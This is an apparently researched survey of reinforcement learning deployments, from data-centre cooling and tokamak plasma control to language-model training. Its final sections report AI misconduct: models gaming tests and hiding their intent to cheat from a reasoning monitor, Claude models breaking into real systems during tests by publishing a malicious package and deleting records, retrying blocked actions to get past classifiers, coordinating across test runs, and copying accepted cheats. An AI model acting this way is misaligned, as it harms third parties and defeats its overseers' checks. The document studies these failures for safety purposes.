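This agent retrained every day, with about 300 new records each time. It needed them because the old logs contained little information about the effects of its actions. The rule-based controller had kept many settings the same, so the networks often learned to ignore those settings and still made accurate predictions. The engineers found this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use moved in a sensible direction. A warehouse operator with years of logs from hand-written software could have the same problem and should make the same check.

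The agent and Trane's rule-based controller alternated days for about three months at each site. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it met the comfort limits about as often as Trane's controller. The comparison is strong, particularly because engineers had tuned Trane's controller beforehand.

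The savings over a full year could be smaller, however. The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the agent saved less in hot weather and under heavy loads. The team also fixed software and adjusted some of the limits during the trial, so the growth in savings over that time can't be attributed to learning alone.

Sources disagree about whether a better-known case, the cooling of Google's data centres, counts as reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) treats it as such, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it without a public first-hand source showing that the controller did more than predict. Luo and colleagues, who include Google staff, describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centres. That supports counting it, although a program that predicts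 the result of each action and picks the best one is close to ordinary predictive control.

Data centres also show why engineers are reluctant to let an agent learn from scratch on site. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) warns that trial and error could overheat the servers and shut them down, so its agent trained on models built from recorded data before it took control.

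### Holding a plasma in shape

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. This gas, called a plasma, can become unstable within milliseconds. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control the shape of the plasma in DIII-D, a research tokamak in San Diego.

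The agents learned with SAC in a physics simulator that varied the plasma's temperature and purity, the starting currents in the magnetic coils and the sensor noise. On the real machine, a small frozen network read the magnetic sensors and sent commands to 18 coils, 4,000 times a second. The standard controller first works out the plasma's shape from the sensor readings, but the network skips that step.

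As a precaution, the team had the standard controller start each discharge (one run of the machine, lasting a few seconds) and hand over to the agent partway through. A separate, faster controller for the plasma's vertical position could stay on. After a half-second test, the agent ran for three seconds in the next discharge. The team switched off the vertical controller during that run, with no visible loss of control.

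That run also exposed an error in the simulator. The agent kept the centre of the plasma in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The plasma's pressure was higher than in the reference case, and the agent's coil currents totalled 15% less. For the next round, the team changed how the simulator handled pressure and trained new agents, which takes less than a day per agent. These kept the shape within 1.5 cm of its target and the centre within 1 cm, even when the heating changed suddenly. Operators can usefully copy this approach of running a short test with a fallback, then fixing the simulator rather than letting the agent experiment on the machine.

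Subbotin and colleagues measured these errors relative to the target shape and did not compare them with the standard controller's errors in matched discharges. Their results show that the learned controller works, but not that it is better than the standard one. Each learned controller also depends on how the coils are connected, so changing the wiring can require a new controller.

The temperature and rotation inside the plasma are harder to control because physics simulators predict them poorly. Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, built a simulator from records of about 16,000 past discharges. Each discharge lasted four to five seconds, so more than a decade of records covered only about 20 hours of plasma. The researchers trained 25 networks to predict how the plasma would develop and used a randomly chosen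 one in each practice run, so that the policy could not rely on the errors of any single network.

Sonker and colleagues added two networks to narrow the sim-to-real gap. One imitated the noisier readings that the controller would get during a live discharge. The other summarised the plasma's recent behaviour, which lets a frozen policy respond differently to conditions that look alike at one instant but develop differently. Together, the networks substantially improved control in tests on recorded conditions. The team claims only that the method is feasible on the real machine.

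### A hundred cars with one policy

On a busy motorway, one driver braking a little too hard can start a wave of braking that travels back through the traffic. In November 2022, a research consortium tried to smooth out such waves with 100 specially equipped cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the cruise-control policy was trained.

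All of the reinforcement learning took place beforehand, in a simulator that replayed recorded drives from the same motorway, and the policy did not change on the road. The reward favoured reasonable gaps and smooth driving as well as low energy use, since a car could save fuel just by stopping. Each car used its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, and did not coordinate with the others. According to Tang and colleagues, hand-set thresholds kept the policy's commands within safe bounds.

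The team observed a trend of 15–20% lower energy use around the controlled cars. They estimated energy use by tracking vehicles with roadside cameras and applying an energy model, not by measuring fuel. Drivers close behind a controlled car seemed to use less energy than those further back, but the traffic around the two groups may have differed for other reasons. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the daily alternation in the cooling trial. A similar motorway trial would switch the controllers on and off at random times.

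The test involved many agents but not the main difficulty of multi-agent learning. All the cars that used this policy ran copies of the same frozen network, so none had to adapt to partners that were still learning. The test is good evidence that a learned policy can run on a large fleet, but it did not show whether the cars in such a fleet can safely learn together.

The ride-hailing company DiDi coordinates vehicles in a more centralised way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that a conventional program matches drivers to passengers every two seconds, while reinforcement learning estimates the future value of having a driver in each place. If two drivers are equally close to a passenger, the program can send the one less likely to be needed where they are. A warehouse could assign deliveries in the same way and leave the driving to separate, well-tested software.

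### Health apps and intensive care

Health apps can't rely on this method because nobody has an accurate simulator of a person. Gazi and colleagues describe apps that decide during the day whether to send someone a message, based on information such as heart rate or reported stress. These apps learn while people use them, and researchers revise them between deployments.

HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, gets little data from each user. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that makes five decisions a day for 90 days, or 450 per user. Even the Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent 100,000 steps. With so little data, this version of HeartSteps used a simple linear model instead of a deep network, and took its starting estimates from an earlier six-week study.

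In that earlier study, the app sent suggestions at random, and their effect faded over time. The designers gave the next version an input tracking how many messages each person had recently received, so that it could send fewer when someone was likely to be tired of them. The first app could not have learned to do this, however long it ran, because it lacked that input.

Some of these programmes have been tested in randomised trials. The REINFORCE trial (Lauffenburger et al., 2024) studied 60 people with diabetes who had electronic pill bottles. One group also received text messages that a learning program tailored to each person. This group's adherence to medication was 13.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). But the other group received no messages, so the trial can't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of a reminder. A third group that received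 randomly chosen messages would have allowed that comparison.

In intensive care, an agent can't experiment with drug doses because a bad decision can kill. *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (Otten, Jagesar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers. Thirty described prototypes or models, and the other six tried to validate them. Every paper reported that the agent outperformed doctors, but only on past patients' records. The reviewers found a high risk of bias throughout and no study showing better outcomes for patients.

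Past patient records are a poor test of an agent because doctors, not the agent, chose the treatments. Suppose an agent would agree with the doctors on 80% of decisions, independently each time, and a patient's care involves 18 decisions. Only 0.8¹⁸, or about 1.8%, of patients would have received the agent's treatment throughout. Researchers can reweight the records or use a model to fill in the rest, but the estimate then depends heavily on a few patients or on the model.

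In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat used 500 recorded episodes from a pricing simulation to rank six discount policies whose true values were known. Even when the recorded discounts were chosen at random, rankings from a learned value function had almost no correlation with the true order (−0.04 on average). The best policy led to market conditions that the records hardly covered. With records from seven different past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70. An operator choosing a new policy from old logs should therefore check whether the logs cover the situations the policy would create, as well as the actions it would take.

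Newer work in intensive care is larger but has the same basic weakness. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, learned a rule for when to start a drug that raises blood pressure. They tested it on the records of more than 10,000 patients at hospitals that had not supplied the training data. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for other differences. This is a good reason to run a trial, but the study was not itself a trial, so doctors may have treated those patients differently because of something the records don't show.

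Rawat's March 2026 survey lists no confirmed deployment in healthcare. The survey counts systems in regular operation, so this is consistent with the trials of health apps. The evidence is therefore strongest for text messages, where a mistake does little harm, and weakest for the treatments where a better policy could save the most lives.

### Petrol prices after the software arrived

In simulations, pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Economists could look for the same effect in Germany's petrol market, where stations must report every price change to a public database and pricing software became widely available in 2017. The working-paper version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) compared stations' profit margins before and after they seemed to adopt the software.

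No record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the economists inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station altered its price, how large its price changes were, and how quickly it responded to rivals. Stations that adopt software may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, they used adoption across the rest of a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt.

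Among stations that adopted the software, average margins rose by about 9% at those with competitors nearby but did not rise at those without. This suggests that the software affected competition and did not simply help stations understand their customers. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be an increase of about 2.2 cents.

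The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software, which would fit programs that slowly learned not to undercut each other. But the economists could not see the algorithms. Some stations may have used reinforcement learning, and others fixed rules such as "match the nearest rival within five minutes". Such rules can also discourage price cuts, because a station gains little by undercutting a rival that responds at once. The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but only indirect evidence about learning agents. A regulator would need the software and its update records, as well as the prices, to tell the two explanations apart.

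### The deployments nobody writes up

Companies and researchers rarely publish failed deployments, which affects almost all the evidence from the field. Suppose 20 firms each test a controller that saves nothing, and random differences in weather and demand give their results a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If only the three best results are published, the reported savings will average about 7%, even if each firm reports its own trial honestly.

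Most research never reaches a field test. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control, not all of them on reinforcement learning. Eighteen were tested only in simulation, and five reached physical equipment or a working data centre. They worked from abstracts, so these numbers are approximate. They also cite a review in which fewer than a quarter of studies on reinforcement learning for building climate control had reached a real building. Readers can't tell from such counts whether a team never tried a field test or tried one, failed and published only its simulations.

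Gains also look much smaller in live comparisons. In the deployments that Rawat's survey counts as confirmed, improvements over the existing system usually range from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, compared with tens of percent to more than 100% in simulations and tests on historical data. Live systems compete with software that engineers have improved for years, which explains some of the difference. In YouTube's video compression project, a learned controller saved 6.28% of data in offline tests but an average of 4% on part of the live traffic.

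The confirmed cases also come mostly from a few very large technology companies, including Google, Meta, Alibaba and DiDi. They make so many decisions that a 1% gain pays for a team of engineers, and can usually measure that gain with a controlled experiment. A warehouse with a dozen robots has neither advantage, so its operator should ask a supplier for results from every site that tried the system, including those that later switched it off.

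## Case reports from language models trained by reinforcement learning

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to predict text from a large collection of writing. Developers then train many of them further by reinforcement learning. Some of the problems known from robots and games have reappeared in these models. In 2026, during tests, language models also broke into real companies' computers, though nobody has traced those break-ins to a single fault in training.

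### How text becomes a sequence of actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some models can call tools, such as a Python interpreter or a search engine. The model writes the call, another program runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues in a new turn.

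*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole turn as one large action made of many small ones. The model gets a single reward at the end, and the discount factor is 1, so a late success counts as much as an early one. The method excludes the tool's output from the update because the model didn't generate those tokens.

The reward usually comes from a preference model or an automatic checker. A preference model is a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how much people would like a new one. A checker compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on a piece of code. Flattery doesn't increase the reward from a checker, but a checker rewards anything that passes, including code that passes for the wrong reason.

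### Learning from four answers

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a common way to turn these rewards into updates. GRPO does without PPO's value network. It samples several answers to the same question and compares them with one another:

advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers to a question, two right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes every token in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, and PPO's clip limits the change. If only one answer is right, it gets +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns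 nothing from the question.

GRPO has no value network and so doesn't bootstrap, which means value estimates can't diverge as they do in Baird's counterexample. But it assigns credit less precisely. If a wrong answer contains ten correct steps and one mistake, GRPO penalises all eleven equally.

### Collapse over several turns

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, survey language models that search for evidence and write reports over many turns. They find that PPO and GRPO work well when the model answers in a single turn but often become unstable over several. The reward drops, gradually or suddenly, and the model starts producing invalid responses. Gradients may explode, and entropy may collapse, which means the model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs and stops exploring.

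One cause in their survey is the "Echo Trap", which Zihan Wang and colleagues described in 2025. The model finds a cautious response that earns some reward and repeats it. GRPO probably makes this worse, because near-identical answers tend to earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and training doesn't push the model towards a better response. Wang and colleagues propose training only on attempts that show meaningful exploration, but Shi and colleagues report that this helps PPO more than GRPO.

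Xue and colleagues found another cause when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematical problems with a Python interpreter. The interpreter's output often differs from the model's pretraining text, which makes the model more likely to sample very low-probability tokens in response. Those tokens become part of the next turn's input, making it even less like the pretraining text. In one example, the model was producing nonsense by the fourth turn.

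Improbable tokens also produce large updates. When an answer was bad, PPO's clip doesn't limit how far the probability ratio can rise. If a token's probability was 0.01% when the model wrote it and is 0.2% a few updates later, the ratio is 20, and in a failed answer that token's gradient is 20 times its normal size. A second factor in the gradient is about 100 times as large for a token with a probability of 0.1% as for one with 99%, if the model was otherwise confident.

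Their remedy is to drop any attempt that contains a void turn, in which the model writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, this raised the score from 20.8% with plain multi-turn training to 50.5%. A model trained without tools had scored 22.1%, so access to the interpreter had not improved the score under plain training. More obvious filters helped much less: dropping the least probable tokens gave 23.3%, and dropping those with the highest ratios gave 26.3%.

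Stopping at a void turn but still training on the failed attempt gave only 26.1%. Xue and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, because the penalty for a late collapse also falls on the good turns before it and teaches the model to avoid long solutions. Their explanation of the collapse doesn't depend on plasticity loss. They also caution that void turns may be a poor warning sign in other kinds of task.

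### One set of weights, two sets of probabilities

Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and calculate updates with another. Both load the same weights and should give each token the same probability, but they round numbers at different points and add them in different orders. The probabilities therefore differ slightly, which makes training slightly off-policy by accident.

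The differences can add up over a long answer. If one program's probabilities were 0.1% higher at every token, its probability for a whole answer of 8,000 tokens would be about 3,000 times higher. In practice, the differences only partly cancel.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed the mismatch between training and inference to the number format. Most developers use BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16, an older format of the same size, it is about 1.001. To compare the formats, they chose 1,460 mathematical questions that a small model already answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually train the model to answer nearly all of them correctly.

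Plain GRPO in BF16 reached a peak training accuracy of 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Reweighting each token delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82% and 88%. Reweighting whole answers kept training stable and reached 95%, but slowly. Training reached 99% when both the program that generates answers and the program that trains the model used FP16. In the runs that collapsed, the disagreement between the two programs grew beforehand, so engineers can use it as an early warning.

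A later study, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found much less benefit from FP16. It tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork, which may change the outputs a great deal. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five mathematical benchmarks over three training seeds.

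| Model | Before training | No correction | FP16 | New correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 28.9 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.2 | 35.8 | 36.1 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.8 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 69.9 |

The uncorrected runs all ended above their starting point, so FP16 had less to fix than in the earlier experiment. Qi and colleagues did see more stable training and higher accuracy with FP16 on a mixture-of-experts model of the same size (30 billion parameters). Engineers therefore can't assume that switching to FP16 will be enough.

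The new correction multiplies each token's update by a weight, the training program's probability for the token divided by the generating program's, and caps the weight when it gets too large. Yu and colleagues vary the cap with the model's confidence, setting it at about 3.07 for a probability of 0.1 and 1.02 for 0.99. A single fixed cap would act mostly on uncertain tokens, even when the two programs disagree no more about them than about other tokens. For example, if the training program's odds for a token are three times the generating program's, the weight is 2.8 when the training program gave the token a probability of 0.1, but only 1.02 when it gave 0.99.

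A bad correction can do more harm than the mismatch it is meant to fix. On the smallest model, a fixed cap of 1.13 cut average accuracy to 8.9%, far below its level before reinforcement learning.

There is less evidence for the largest models. One source of the rule of ignoring tokens whose weight falls outside a fixed range is a 2025 report by Ling Team and Inclusion AI on training a model of about a trillion parameters. When Yu and colleagues tested the rule, it raised the smallest model's average from 31.0% to 34.2%, but they tested no models above 30 billion parameters, so their results can't show how much it helps at a trillion.

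Newer software may also widen the mismatch. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that some generating programs use even less precise arithmetic to save time and memory, and it still lists collapse among the consequences. Other remedies try to remove the mismatch at its source. According to *FP8-RL* (2026), engineers can record which subnetworks the generating program used and reuse them in training, or align the two programs until their results match bit for bit.

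### When a model learns to cheat the test

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as the CoastRunners agent did. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

Penalising cheating can teach a model to hide it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had a monitor read a model's written reasoning and made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to cheat.

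To test whether cheating learned in training leads to worse behaviour elsewhere, Anthropic trained a variant of its Claude Opus 4.8 model in environments that encouraged reward hacking. It then put the model in a simplified simulation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model had to retrieve a secret but had no honest way to do so, and the instructions said that exploiting an unrelated weakness wouldn't count.

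The variant attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26% to 52%). Eight ordinary Claude models never did, including the standard Opus 4.8, the closest comparison. This is good evidence that training on reward hacks can make such attacks more likely. It doesn't show how likely they are after ordinary training, where developers try to remove exploitable tasks. The researchers made the attack technically easy to measure willingness rather than skill.

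### Four break-ins during tests

Claude models also broke into real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases. Anthropic found a fourth in August and in September published a fuller assessment based mainly on the first three.

All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that the released versions have.

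- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.
- An internal research model gained access to an outside system, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real.
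- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause and believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. In July it treated the incidents as mainly operational failures, but it no longer does. It now also faults the models for pursuing the task recklessly and for biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that the systems were real.

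The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5, which wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Researchers edited what the model had seen and restarted it from points in the record. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same tool outputs one at a time, were also much more likely to call them real.

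The research model may have stopped by chance. When researchers reran it from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic searched its training process for a root cause of these behaviors but didn't find a definitive one. Its classifiers flagged milder biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late, whereas one would expect an increase if training had been rewarding it. The company suspects that reward hacking explains why some models try to escape test environments more often than others, but it hasn't confirmed this.

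Some reinforcement learning environments set an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic dropped these from the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now calls that a mistake and a likely contributor to the model's biased reasoning. Researchers later took a copy from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with more such environments. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, its average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8, while the released model scored 4.1. Both models improved with further reinforcement learning, so the choice of training tasks seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning itself.

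The incidents also reverse the sim-to-real problem in robotics, where a policy can fail because its simulator was wrong about the world. Mythos 5 treated the real world as a simulation. Many of its training tasks had been simulations, and it had used this to justify reckless acts in only about 0.025% of episodes.

In these four cases Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test that year by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, copies of the model in that test used public code repositories to coordinate with other agents across test runs. Anthropic is assessing its own products, so the independent investigation it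 has commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, will be an important check.

### Monitors in the place of shields

Shields guarantee safety in small, known environments, but they can't be used on the internet because nobody can list all its states and mark the dangerous ones. Developers instead use other models to judge each action. Anthropic ran several of these monitors on the records of the first three incidents.

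A classifier that can block actions in the developer's coding product would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action in a different way. This is a known weakness of blocking individual actions without changing the agent's goal.

A second monitor reviewed the record afterwards and flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers hid the model's written reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. The model's claim to be in a simulation had evidently influenced this monitor too. But hiding the reasoning isn't always better, since the monitor caught the research model only because that model had described the harm in its reasoning. Operators would benefit from running the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

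### Cheating that spreads without learning

Vaid studied whether agents pick up cheating from one another, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The models' weights were fixed throughout. Each agent got a programming problem and instructions that forbade cheating. One of the problem's tests was faulty, and no correct solution could pass it. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

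Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their team-mates' code. When the record held only honest work, 4% cheated, and when it showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% did. Of 68 single agents told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated as well. Agents seem to treat an acceptance label as permission, but the cheat also shows them a method that works, and that method stays in the record after a rejection. A warning from an honest team-mate cut cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but only to 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

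Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

If a model's weights are fixed, the effect of seeing an accepted cheat should last only as long as the text that records it, and the results mostly fit this. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Clearing an agent's memory may therefore achieve much of what retraining would achieve for a robot.

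The results come mostly from one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so models may rank differently in different settings.

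### Teams in which nobody checks

Teams of AI agents can also do harm when no member breaks a rule. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) first reported this for Claude models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why it happens. Both studies used already trained models and did no further training.

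In one task, agents wrote a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because treating only the 27 of 28 sepsis patients needed to reach 95% in the test set, and discharging the other 73 patients, would cost an average of $1,445 a patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

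A team of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases than a single agent using the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for two other recent models, and 5 or less for two weaker ones. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Results from testing a model alone, or in a team on a different task, therefore don't predict how a team of its copies will behave.

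Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer on a team handled one part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it would miss sick patients, or fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, so diffusion of responsibility can't fully explain the results.

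Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. This raised the sepsis score by about 32 points over the ordinary team. The safety goal applied to the whole team, like the minimum distance between two drones, but the software team's problem was easier to solve because one agent could inspect and change all the work.

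Agents did not learn at the same time in either study, so they did not create moving targets for one another. This problem could arise if developers trained new models on the work of such teams. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that gets into the training data would have a lasting effect.
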